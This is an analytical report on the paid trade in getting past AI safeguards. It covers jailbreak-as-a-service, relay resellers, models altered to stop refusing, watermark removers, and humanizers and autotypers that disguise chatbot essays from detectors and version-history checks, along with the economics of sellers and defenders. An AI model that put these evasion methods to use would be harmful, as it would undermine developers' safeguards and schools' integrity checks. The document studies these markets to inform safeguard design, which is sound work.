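# The Commercial Market for Defeating AI Safeguards, and What It Means for Safeguard Design

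## AI safeguards and the people who try to get past them

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or trace misuse of an AI system or its output. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a weapon. Others are separate from it, such as account bans, invisible marks in generated pictures, and programs that estimate whether a student's essay came from a chatbot. A commercial market has developed for workarounds, which are methods of getting past a safeguard. Its customers are people who could not or would not find a workaround themselves. How well a safeguard stands up to them depends a good deal on who operates it and whether the operator can still change it once it is in use.

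### Five kinds of safeguard

Developers usually train a model to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they rated well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse those attacks. People usually get past refusal training by finding a jailbreak, an input that draws out the forbidden help anyway. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can retrain it when a jailbreak surfaces, but it needs examples of the failure first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a cat-and-mouse game, in which leading models now resist most of the published jailbreaks and attackers keep finding new ones. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight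 model. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and whoever holds it can train the refusals out. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

Filters are separate programs, run by the company that hosts the model, that check what goes into the model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One filter screens the user's request, and the other screens the answer while the model is still producing it. Both learn from artificial examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so the company can change the rules and retrain the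 filters when a new threat appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes a disguised answer easier to spot. The design also saves computing power by running its more demanding check only on content that a simpler one has flagged. Getting past a filter means obtaining the harmful answer without triggering the filter. Developers use filters alongside the model's training because a filter may still stop a jailbreak that gets past the training. An open-weight model run on a private computer has no filter unless the user installs one.

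Account controls govern who may use a model. The company selling access can ask for proof of identity, refuse connections from certain countries, and ban accounts whose conversations show signs of misuse. It can tighten any of these controls without retraining the model. Identifying which accounts to block is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some misuse is difficult to detect, and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research. People get past account controls by using the genuine model under an identity, or from a place, that the company would have refused.

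Marks on AI output help people find out afterwards where a text, picture or recording came from, but they don't prevent anyone from making it. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in the output itself. Bengio and colleagues explain that hidden watermarks can be distinctive word choices, subtle patterns in pixels or patterns in a sound wave. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record, but the record is separate from the content and can be lost or removed. The developer of the generator usually adds the mark, while platforms and researchers look for it. The developer can change the mark on future output but not on files already in circulation. People can get past a mark by removing it or damaging it until software can no longer read it, so a missing mark is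 weak evidence that a human made the file. They can also forge marks.

AI-text detectors estimate from wording alone whether an AI model wrote a text, so the text needs no embedded mark. The firms that run them are often not the ones that build the chatbots. Turnitin, which has long supplied plagiarism software to schools and universities, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels sentences above a threshold as AI, and reports the labelled share of the document as a percentage. It can revise the detector at any time, as it did for English in October 2026, but an old essay keeps its score unless someone resubmits it. Getting past a detector means submitting AI text that it scores as human. Guidance from the University of Kentucky notes that a plagiarism checker can point to the matching document, whereas a detector gives an estimate that can't be checked against a source.

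### Error rates and thresholds

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags as AI-made, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-made items it misses. Suppose a hypothetical detector checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and flags every essay that scores above some threshold.

| Threshold | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Honest essays flagged (of 900) | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
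|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 9 | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| Low | 95 | 90 | 5% | 10% | 51% |

Lowering the threshold flags 15 more AI essays, but it also flags 81 more by honest writers. The share of flagged essays that were written by AI falls from nine in ten to just over half.

The cause is overlap. Some people write prose that a chatbot could just as well have produced, so their essays and the chatbot's land on the same stretch of the scale, and any line through that stretch leaves some of them on the wrong side. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the floor that this puts under a detector's errors. Let TV, the total variation distance, measure how far apart human and AI writing lie, from 0 when the two are statistically identical to 1 when no text could come from both. If AI and human essays are equally common, the best possible detector has an average error rate of

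½ × (1 − TV).

At a total variation distance of 0.9, this error floor is one essay in twenty. Better engineering can bring a detector closer to the floor but not below it. Longer essays can lower the floor because they may carry more evidence.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common AI writing is among the essays. Schnell considers a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human essays. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. This is one reason a score of "98% AI" does not mean a 98% chance that the student used AI. The score also may not be a probability at all (Turnitin's is a share of sentences).

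Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that a university has no single human style to compare an essay with. Some students, such as those writing in a second language or to a rigid format, may write much closer to AI output than others do, and the marker generally doesn't know which students these are. Suppose a share p of students write within distance d of AI output, on the same TV scale. A detector that catches a share b of AI text must then flag honest work, averaged over all students, at a rate of at least

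p × (b − d).

If two sources lie within distance d of each other, any detector's flag rates for them differ by at most d, so it flags these students almost as often as it flags the machine. With p at 10%, d at 0.05 and b at 80%, the rate is 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 students submitting one essay each.

Garland says those inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or d directly. The inequality also works in reverse. If a detector caught 80% of AI text with a false positive rate of 1%, at most about 1.3% of students could write that close to a machine. Turnitin aims for a false positive rate under 1%, so either few students fall in the overlap or the detector misses a good deal of AI text. The trade-off must exist wherever there is overlap, but its size has to be measured.

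Turnitin has chosen to let some AI-written text go undetected to reduce the risk of false positives. For this reason, it shows no score between 1% and 19%, according to its *AI writing detection model* guide. It also warns that a document it marks as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, described the missed text as a deliberate trade-off in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

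Teachers then apply their own cut-offs. One Ohio teacher in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) looks further into an essay only when the detector puts the likelihood of AI use above 50%. A Maryland teacher lowered the grade of Ailsa Ostovitz, 17, over a reported probability of 30.76%. Ostovitz said she had written the piece herself, and after the teacher met with her mother, the teacher no longer believed she had used AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), one detector's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels counted as AI use and the confidence threshold was lowered. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found no threshold that kept all its error measures low.

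Filters and account bans involve the same choice. A stricter filter on chemistry questions stops more would-be poisoners and turns away more chemistry students.

### Casual evaders, skilled evaders and customers

A casual evader gives up, or never tries, when a safeguard takes a little effort or money to get past. A student who would have submitted a chatbot's essay writes his own after hearing that the school uses a detector. Someone else closes the window when a chatbot refuses a request. A safeguard can have many gaps and still stop most people like these.

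Motivated evaders are either skilled evaders, who put effort into finding workarounds, or customers, who buy workarounds that someone else found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, which gives some idea of what skilled evaders find when somebody organises them. A customer may have no idea how a workaround works, and may be no more skilled than a casual evader. Because customers can use money in place of expertise, a safeguard that relied on the expertise being rare loses some of its protection. These labels describe how a person behaves towards one particular safeguard, so the same student can be a customer when dealing with essay detectors and a casual evader when a chatbot refuses him something.

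Four trades serve the customer:

- Humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors or readers take it for human writing, and autotypers type the finished text into a document slowly, with false corrections, to imitate a person at work.
- Watermark removers strip or damage the marks that identify pictures, video and other media as AI-made.
- Sellers of model access offer either jailbreak-as-a-service, in which the seller's interface supplies the jailbreak to a mainstream model, or a relay service, an unauthorised reseller that passes customers' requests to an AI company through pooled accounts.
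- Suppliers of uncensored models offer open-weight models that somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

Some customers are hard to classify. Suppose a student writes her own essay, fears that a detector will flag it, and pays a humanizer to rewrite it until it passes. In a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students, 52% named being falsely accused of cheating as a cause of stress, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). (Studiosity, a student support company, commissioned the poll, which measured worry, not purchases.) The student is a motivated evader in that she paid to get past a safeguard, but she had nothing to hide from it, because the essay she wrote contained no AI text.

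The humanizer probably uses a language model, so the essay the student hands in is partly machine-written even though her original was not. A few years ago, this could have helped her. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of genuine essays by non-native English speakers, and the average rate of wrongful flags fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. Turnitin has since trained its English detector to look for the output of paraphrasers and humanizers, and says it will probably flag text from Grammarly's AI paraphrasing feature. The student may therefore be correctly flagged for using AI because she paid for a tool to avoid being wrongly flagged.

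Whether she has also broken a rule depends on where she studies, and the rule is often unclear. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academia has no consensus on what separates acceptable AI-assisted writing from dishonesty. Ostovitz tries to get past detectors without buying anything or putting AI text into her work. She now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the flagged sentences herself, which NPR reports adds about half an hour to each assignment.

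A student who pays for a humanizer still counts as a customer, whatever the reason for buying it. Some of these customers are honest writers, so counting customers overstates the number of cheats. How many are honest depends partly on where schools set the threshold for flagging an essay. In the example of 1,000 essays, lowering the threshold raised the number of honest writers with a flag to worry about from 9 to 90.

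## What changes when a way past a safeguard is for sale

When one skilled person sells a workaround, thousands of unskilled people can use it, so skill no longer limits how many get past the safeguard. Suppose one person in ten thousand could write a jailbreak good enough to get past a chatbot's training and filters. Once that person sells access to it through a website, the other 9,999 only need to pay to use it.

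Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers described this idea for copy protection, before AI safeguards existed, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They called a system vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by breaking one copy also works on every other copy. In a stronger system, each new attacker still has to do the work.

AI safeguards differ in how hard they are to beat in bulk. A jailbreak that works from one customer's account will often work from a thousand others. Account bans are harder to beat this way, because somebody has to supply a new account for every banned customer. So a jailbreak seller's costs come mostly at the start, while an account seller has to keep paying for new accounts as long as customers keep losing them.

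### The buyer's sum and the seller's

A simple model shows where a defender can still make a difference once this trade exists. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A buyer pays for a workaround when

V > p + q + r × L.

V is what a month of getting past the safeguard is worth to the buyer, and p is the monthly price. q is the value lost when the workaround gives a worse result than the buyer wanted, such as a clumsy essay or a less capable chatbot. The last term is the chance of getting caught, r, multiplied by the penalty, L.

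A student might value a month of undetected AI essays at $60 and expect to lose $10 of that to bad rewriting. She puts the chance of getting caught at 2% and the damage at $1,000, so she expects to lose another $20 that way. She would pay up to $30, so she buys a $20 subscription. If she thought the chance was 4%, her limit would fall to $10 and she wouldn't subscribe. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to get caught, which gives sellers a reason to advertise a low chance.

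A seller profits when

n × T × (p − c) > F.

Here n is the number of customers, c is the monthly cost of serving each one, and F is the cost of finding the workaround. T is the workaround's lifetime, the number of months from its first sale to the defender's fix.

Suppose that F is $20,000, p is $20, c is $5 and n is 1,000. The seller clears $15 on each customer, or $15,000 a month. If the defender's fix comes after one month, the seller loses $5,000. If it comes after two, the seller makes $10,000. The defender can also cut the seller's profit without a faster fix, by reducing the number of customers or raising the cost of serving them.

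| Case | Monthly margin | Result if the fix takes one month | Result if the fix takes two months | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15,000 | −$5,000 | +$10,000 | 1.3 months |
| Half the customers (n = 500) | $7,500 | −$12,500 | −$5,000 | 2.7 months |
| Dearer to serve (c = $15) | $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$10,000 | 4 months |

Raising c to $15 hurts this seller more than halving n, because it removes two-thirds of his margin on every customer. An AI company might raise c by banning his accounts more often, so that he has to keep buying new ones. Blocking his payments would mostly lower n. If every customer were like the student who fears a 4% chance of getting caught, the seller would have to cut his price to $10. His margin would fall to $5 a customer, and he would again need four months to break even.

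A seller who wants to stay in business after a fix has to find another workaround and pay F again. In the starting case, he makes an average profit of $5,000 a month if the defender closes every gap after two months, but loses $5,000 a month, and presumably gives up, if the defender takes only one month.

### Where the model fails

Many people give workarounds away for reputation, out of curiosity, for research, or because they dislike the safeguard. With p at zero, the seller's condition can never hold, but these people release workarounds anyway, so a defender can't stop them by making workarounds unprofitable. A quick fix still helps because it shortens the time a free workaround is useful. Free workarounds also compete with paid ones, so a seller who faces them has to offer something extra, such as convenience or support.

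The model is also of little use when F is close to zero. A seller who can start in an afternoon by connecting a website to someone else's language model recovers his costs almost at once, so no realistic fix comes soon enough to make him lose money. Competitors can do the same, which should push the price down towards c, the cost of serving a customer. The defender can then raise the price only by raising c.

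Nobody can fix some safeguards after release, such as the refusals in a downloaded open-weight model or the watermark in a picture already in circulation. For these, T is unlimited, so any seller with a positive margin and a steady supply of customers eventually recovers F, however large, although customers may turn to free copies first.

### Paid CAPTCHA solving

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, traditionally a line of distorted letters, that a website uses to stop programs from opening accounts or posting comments in bulk. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the businesses that sold the answers. They bought from eight services over about five months, signed up as workers on two sites that supplied those services, and interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E. The trade had two branches, software and human labour, and the model fits them very differently.

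Software solvers had a high F and a short T. A program that could read puzzles from reCaptcha, a popular supplier, became public in mid-December 2009. It solved 18% of the puzzles then in use, compared with 75–90% for people. By late January 2010, reCaptcha had changed its puzzles, and nobody had updated the program by the time of the study. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to write and got 30% of its answers right would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand puzzles. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too quickly.

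The study also suggests that a seller who finds more customers may shorten the lifetime of his own product, an effect the simple model leaves out. When many people use a solver, the overall share of puzzles that a site's visitors get right changes, and an alert site responds by replacing its puzzles. The same may be true of hosted AI models, since a jailbreak that thousands of people use gives the company more examples to find and train against.

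Human solvers avoided this problem because a site can't set a puzzle that people fail without also turning away its own visitors. The workaround therefore took almost no effort to discover and would keep working indefinitely. Competition then drove down pay and prices, as the model predicts. Workers could earn as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, but by 2010 a common rate was 75 cents and some earned 50 cents. Customers commonly paid $2 per thousand, and the cheapest services charged $1. At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of the answers were right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Changing the puzzle gained a site very little time. In December 2009, Microsoft introduced a puzzle that asked visitors to tell cats from dogs, and about five weeks later one service was selling answers to it at $4 per thousand, double its usual price. Fewer than half of those answers were right.

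By then a million CAPTCHA answers cost as little as $1,000, so the puzzles didn't keep determined spammers out. Motoyama and colleagues argue that the puzzles still cut into spammers' profits. They used an earlier estimate, which they warn is a single data point, that an email advertising pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001. At that rate, a new webmail account had to send about 100 messages to pay for its CAPTCHA, and the spammer lost money if the site closed the account sooner. A blog with few readers might be safe with a CAPTCHA alone, because spam there was worth less than the answer cost. Customers with efficient businesses kept buying answers, and Mr. E reported that five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of his traffic.

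CAPTCHAs also let a site reserve its more expensive checks for suspicious cases. Google, for example, asked for a code sent by text message only after someone had solved a CAPTCHA and then done something unusual, such as opening several accounts from one internet address, so most honest visitors were never asked for a code.

The journalist Brian Krebs took a harsher view on his site, Krebs on Security, in 2012. He argued that as long as people will solve puzzles for pennies a day, CAPTCHAs remain an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups. This doesn't really contradict the study, which concedes that CAPTCHAs fail to prevent automated access and defends them only as a way to limit it. At a tenth of a cent per answer, CAPTCHAs limited only people who expected to earn less than that from an account.

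Raising the price by other means has its own drawbacks. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, expressed doubt that governments could hinder CAPTCHA-solving services enough to raise their prices. It added that higher prices would deter some legitimate outsourcing.

### Phone-verified accounts and what their price measures

A text-message code costs more to beat than a CAPTCHA because it ties each account to a phone number. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) measured the difference at Google. By then, the price of a CAPTCHA answer had fallen to 0.07 cents and that of an email account to about half a cent, while phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 to 50 cents each. The researchers bought 2,217 phone-verified accounts from seven merchants. All of them worked on delivery, but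 68% had been shut down within a month.

They also followed the merchants' public price lists for eight months, during which the price of Google accounts fell by 30–40%. Attackers had found free internet phone services that gave a number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, so passing the phone check cost little more than solving the CAPTCHA. In January, Google blocked those numbers and limited some other kinds of number to one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, one internet carrier had supplied the numbers for only 12% of them, down from 80% before.

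Thomas and colleagues recommend watching the prices merchants charge for fake accounts as an early warning that a defence is failing. A company sees only the fake accounts it catches, and a fall in that number could mean either that there are fewer fakes or that they are harder to detect. A merchant's price reflects the cost of getting past the check, even when the company notices nothing.

The price of getting past a phone check now depends heavily on the country. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, drew on a daily price index of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom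 and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attributed the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. These rules protect a platform only if it matters where an account comes from. An account registered cheaply in Russia can post about American politics on Facebook, and most readers won't notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an attacker there often needs a local one. Verifications for those two apps averaged $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.08 for Meta.

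A list price can mislead, though, because it leaves out failures. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged the same for every attempt, each successful verification through the first would cost over four times as much. Accounts that soon disappear also raise the real cost. In the 2014 market, accounts sold at $100 per thousand cost 10 cents each, but 68% were gone in a month, so each remaining account had cost about 31 cents.

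Using one SIM card for several accounts lowers the real cost of each. *Identity Amortization* (2026) reworks the 2014 figures, in which a single verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents. A code verifies one account, but the paper assumes a card verifies five, so even a 42-cent card costs 8.4 cents an account. Sellers today can spread the cost further, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge work, says that vendors recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and profit on the rest. A workaround may therefore be cheap on one platform mainly because people buying verifications for other platforms have already paid for the card.

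Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of Telegram verifications rose by an average of 12% and the price of WhatsApp verifications by 15%, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying more of them. These increases did not show that the safeguards had become stronger. Price works best as a measure of a safeguard's strength when the defender compares prices for the same kind of product over time and knows of no surge in buyers that would explain a change.

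Jon Roozenbeek, the Cambridge study's other co-lead, called these costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They are trivial for a scammer who hopes to take hundreds of dollars from one victim. But a spammer who earned only $0.00001 a message, as in the older estimate, would have to send 10,000 messages to cover the 10-cent cost of a British verification, 100 times as many as he needed to cover the cost of a CAPTCHA. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests social media platforms every year by buying fake engagement, found in its sixth round that fake engagement was still widely available.

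The effect is larger when a platform also limits what each account can do. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) analyzes such a case for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. An attacker who needs N votes and can cast m from each account must buy N/m accounts. At 26 cents an account, 1,000 votes would cost $26 if each account could cast ten, and $260 if each could cast one. Honest voters often pay nothing, since they already have the phone number or email address the site asks for.

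This protection depends on the attacker needing many accounts. Someone banned from a chatbot who wants one new account has to get past the phone check only once, and few people who want an account would be put off by 26 cents. A student using a humanizer on one essay is in much the same position, because evading detection once may be worth many times the fee to her.

### Copy protection, where the workaround was often free

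Biddle and colleagues considered copy protection, a safeguard whose workarounds were mostly free. They used "darknet" to mean any way of sharing copies, from friends swapping discs to file-sharing networks. Their argument starts from three assumptions: some users of any mass-market film, song or program will be able to get it in a form they can copy; people will copy things that interest them if they can; and fast connections link those people. It follows that one expert removing the protection from one copy is enough, because everybody else can download that copy.

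On this view, the strength of the protection matters less than how easily unlocked copies spread. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless. A weak system would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break the protection. Real networks are in between, and a defender gains from anything that slows the copies down or makes them harder to find. When a court made Napster, an early music-sharing service, remove songs from its central index, its users left as the selection shrank.

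The DVD was an enormous commercial success even though programmers defeated its scrambling system. Their code spread across websites and even onto T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Biddle and colleagues observed that in 2002 a person had to be very determined, or very short of money, to download a film when a legal rental cost a few dollars. Songs were much smaller files, and the free networks already provided them with excellent service. So films were protected partly by the inconvenience of downloading them, which faster connections would reduce. Biddle and colleagues also expected companies to stay mostly legal and to police their own networks, which means a large L in the buyer's sum.

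This evidence is weaker than that from the CAPTCHA and phone studies. Biddle and colleagues offered an argument and a forecast with few measurements, and they admit that the effect of copy protection is hard to quantify. Existing systems had typically held for months or years, but people had little interest in most of the material they protected and could get it unprotected elsewhere.

They concluded that a seller of music or films would probably earn more by selling unprotected files and competing with the free networks on convenience and price. A lock on a song restricts only the people who buy it, so a stronger lock can make the legal version worse than the free copy. In the model, selling unprotected files this way reduces V, because buyers gain less from a workaround when the legitimate product is cheap and easy to use. AI-text detectors can instead raise V for honest students who fear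 being falsely flagged.

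## Humanizers and autotypers: what is sold, at what price and to whom

A humanizer's customer usually pastes AI text into a web page, picks a tone or reading level, and copies out a version meant to pass as human writing. Sellers rarely disclose how the rewriting works, but anyone can compare the text before and after. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested 2,568 versions of academic abstracts on Undetectable AI, one of the best-known services. The average length rose from 180 words to 229, and the rewrites used fewer long words and less of the standard academic vocabulary that tends to go with a high AI-detection score.

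Several older services do something similar, and one program can often do more than one of these jobs.

| Service | What the customer brings | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker | Their own draft | The same draft with its errors corrected |
| Paraphraser | Any text, including someone else's | The same content in different words |
| Humanizer | Usually a chatbot's text | The same content, worded to pass as a person's |
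| Essay mill | An assignment and a deadline | A finished essay |

A humanizer's customer already has an essay and pays to disguise where it came from, whereas essay mills, which several countries have outlawed, sell the essay itself. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes essay mill sites that promise custom essays within days or hours to anyone who clicks through a few drop-down menus.

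Paraphrasers are much closer to humanizers, and sometimes the two differ only in their marketing. In June 2026 Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, released a free tool called Academic Humanizer. Its web page advertised it as a way to "strip the AI tells" from papers and grant proposals. After others raised concerns, the page advertised clarity and voice instead, according to Jim Shimabukuro, an editor who compiled an overview of the market with ChatGPT's help.

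Grammarly is the hardest product to classify. It has been around for 17 years, mostly as a powerful spell-checker. A New York Times investigation of June 2026, also published in The Star as *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era*, found that Grammarly now writes text from scratch, paraphrases published work that a student copies into it, humanizes text, and replaces phrases that might set off a detector. It also offers professors an "authorship" tool, which looks for signs of AI misconduct in a document's version history, the record of edits that Word and Google Docs keep. Grammarly's owner says the humanizer isn't meant for getting past detectors, and it tells students to cite each use of AI. In a TikTok post, Grammarly invites students to "spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you".

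This works as a humanizer, whatever the company intends, because a teacher may take the rewritten text for the student's own. But many Grammarly customers only want their punctuation corrected, so a school that banned humanizers would have to decide which Grammarly features its students may use. George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, told the New York Times that he finds apps marketed openly for cheating less of a problem than those marketed as help. He is right about casual evaders in particular, because someone who would never look for a humanizer may already have one installed.

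### Prices and reach

Premium tools typically cost $10 to $20 a month, the New York Times reported. GradPilot's blog post *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?* gives the same range for almost every humanizer and adds that sellers charge by the word, with a free allowance of perhaps 250 words, too few for most essays. The cheapest Undetectable AI plan that Shimabukuro lists costs $9.99 a month for 10,000 words, or about $1.50 for a 1,500-word essay if the customer uses the whole allowance. The student in the earlier example, who was willing to pay up to $30 a month, could afford any plan in this range.

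A seller needs very little to start. Undetectable AI lets other companies sell its detector and humanizer under their own brands. One typing app was registered in the name of a professor at Emory University's medical school. When the New York Times asked him about it, he said his teenage son had developed and marketed it, and the app soon vanished. Ding's tool is a set of instructions that anyone can copy into a general-purpose chatbot. For businesses like these, F is close to zero in the seller's sum.

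With F that low, competition should keep prices near the cost of serving a customer, but $10 a month is probably well above the cost of running a language model over a few essays. Sellers may be spending the difference on advertising. Students may also have trouble telling a good humanizer from a bad one, and may not shop around to save a few dollars the night before a deadline.

Nobody publishes audited sales figures, so the best neutral evidence of reach is estimated web traffic. Exploding Topics' *Most Popular Writing and Editing Services Websites in the World* (2025), which uses Semrush data, gives Undetectable AI 6.6 million visits in November 2025 and the next most visited humanizer 6.4 million. The two most visited detectors, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, had 45 million between them, about three and a half times as many as the two humanizers combined. The top 20 doesn't include Grammarly or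 QuillBot, which are large writing suites with humanizers, so these figures miss people who humanize text inside a bigger product. The only figure for early 2026 is a rank from Similarweb (2026), which placed another humanizer site 7,311th in the world in February.

Visits are a poor guide to sales. GradPilot repeats an outside estimate that Undetectable AI takes in about $3.7 million. If that is a year's revenue, and every customer pays between $10 and $20 a month, the company has between 15,000 and 31,000 subscribers at a time. Both assumptions are shaky, and the company also sells to businesses. Still, the result is far smaller than the several million visits a month or the two million "active users" that the company announced in 2023, so most visitors probably try the free allowance and leave without subscribing.

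### Autotypers and version history

Many teachers now look at how a document was written as well as how it reads. If 1,000 words appear in a Google document all at once, the student may have pasted them from a chatbot. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends that schools never act on a detector's flag without also looking at the drafting history.

Autotypers, which type out a finished text at a human pace, are a response to those teachers. One seller advertises "believable typos and fixes" and typing that continues in the background after the student steps away. Another tells customers who are tired, or out with friends, that "the document looks like you wrote it". Some products combine an autotyper with a humanizer, so one subscription is meant to get a text past both the detector and a check of the version history.

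Version history appeals to schools partly because honest students create it just by writing. A student whose essay gets a high AI score can open the document and show her teacher three evenings of false starts. Autotypers make that defence less convincing, because a teacher who knows about them has less reason to trust a messy history. But a sudden block of pasted text remains suspicious, so teachers will still catch students who haven't heard of autotypers or can't be bothered to use one.

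### How sellers present themselves

*Dramaturgies Of Deception*, by Roe, Perkins and colleagues, is the most systematic survey of humanizer websites. They catalogued 55 sites through a structured web search and used their own scoring guide to assess the identity each site projected. They then closely analysed the words, images and design of three of the sites. Their framework comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday social life to a stage performance in which people manage the impression they make.

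The three sites that Roe and colleagues read closely offered free and paid versions and seemed to do much the same thing. Their sales pitches did not mention misconduct. The sellers presented humanizing as a sensible response to surveillance and faulty detectors, made vague appeals to advanced technology, and implied that universities and corporations endorsed them. Because the researchers chose the sites deliberately, their reading is better evidence of how the pitch works than of how common each part is among sellers.

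Sellers who avoid the subject of cheating may still talk about detectors. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* reports that some explicitly promise their output will escape detection and fool educators, without saying why a student would need to do so. In the article's tests, run by a teacher, the output fooled detectors only some of the time.

The pitch is blunter on social media. The New York Times found many videos on TikTok and YouTube telling students that they can let AI do their homework and won't get caught. Such videos may work better when they look like a tip from another student, and only some carry an advertising label. Carter Smith, an influencer with 6.5 million TikTok followers, posted an unlabelled video showing how an app called Grubby AI can make a ChatGPT essay look as if a person had typed it. He had previously identified himself as a paid partner of the app. It is unclear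 whether he was paid for that video, because neither he, his agency nor the company answered the newspaper's interview requests.

Larger companies also reach students through agencies and marketers, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a claim. One TikTok account showed a young woman handing a five-page lab report to Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser. A Perplexity spokesman said the company had dropped an advertising agency that had "taken liberties". The investigation, recounted in Constantin's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (2026), also found that a marketer had invented a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero to students.

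### Concealment and fear

Humanizers are bought both by people who want to hide that a chatbot wrote their text and by honest writers who fear being falsely accused of using one. Sellers don't need to know which kind of customer they have, and nobody has measured what share of customers each group makes up.

The available surveys cover students' behaviour and worries but don't show who buys humanizers or autotypers. About two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, according to the New York Times, while about 9% admitted outright cheating in one large study. People under-report cheating, so the true share is probably higher. In Packback's *Student Survey Report*, the education company's January 2026 poll of almost 700 college students, nearly three in four were at least moderately concerned about being wrongly accused.

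Discussion on Reddit suggests that both motives are common. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) sorted posts from education forums by topic and classed 19,556 as personal stories of accusation, punishment and appeal. Another 16,051 concerned the quality of AI writing and ways to avoid detection. These numbers don't give a ratio of honest students to cheats, because some of the accused were presumably guilty and the second group also includes people discussing how to recognise AI prose.

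More detection gives both groups more reason to buy. In a 2025 survey cited by Fortune (2026), 43% of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors regularly, and another 27% had tried them. Universities that set a maximum AI score add to the demand by giving writers a number to get under. Giray (2026), in *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity*, argues that students and researchers increasingly use humanizers to comply with such limits, which he considers arbitrary.

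The limits can catch people who did most of their own writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on existing abstracts that a chatbot had polished. One detector flagged 64–80% of them and another 38–49%, depending on when the original appeared. The chatbot was told to improve the prose generally, which is heavier editing than a grammar check, but a student allowed to edit that way would have good reason to worry about her score.

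Some sellers offer only the detector's score. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026) that a student can pay a few dollars for a report from the same detector that the university uses. Reports are sold singly, in bulk or by monthly subscription. The detector's maker deals only with institutions, and it is unclear how the sellers get access. The student reads the report, edits the essay and may buy several more reports before the score looks safe.

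This can harm an honest student. Sellers often promise that the plagiarism checker won't keep a copy of the draft, but they can't guarantee it. If it keeps one, it may match the final essay to the student's own draft, and complaints under some sellers' advertisements suggest this has happened. Moorhouse and Jia also noticed that many sellers raise their prices when final essays are due, much as the price of Telegram verifications rises before elections. Their account rests on advertisements and conversations with students and colleagues, so the size of the trade remains unknown.

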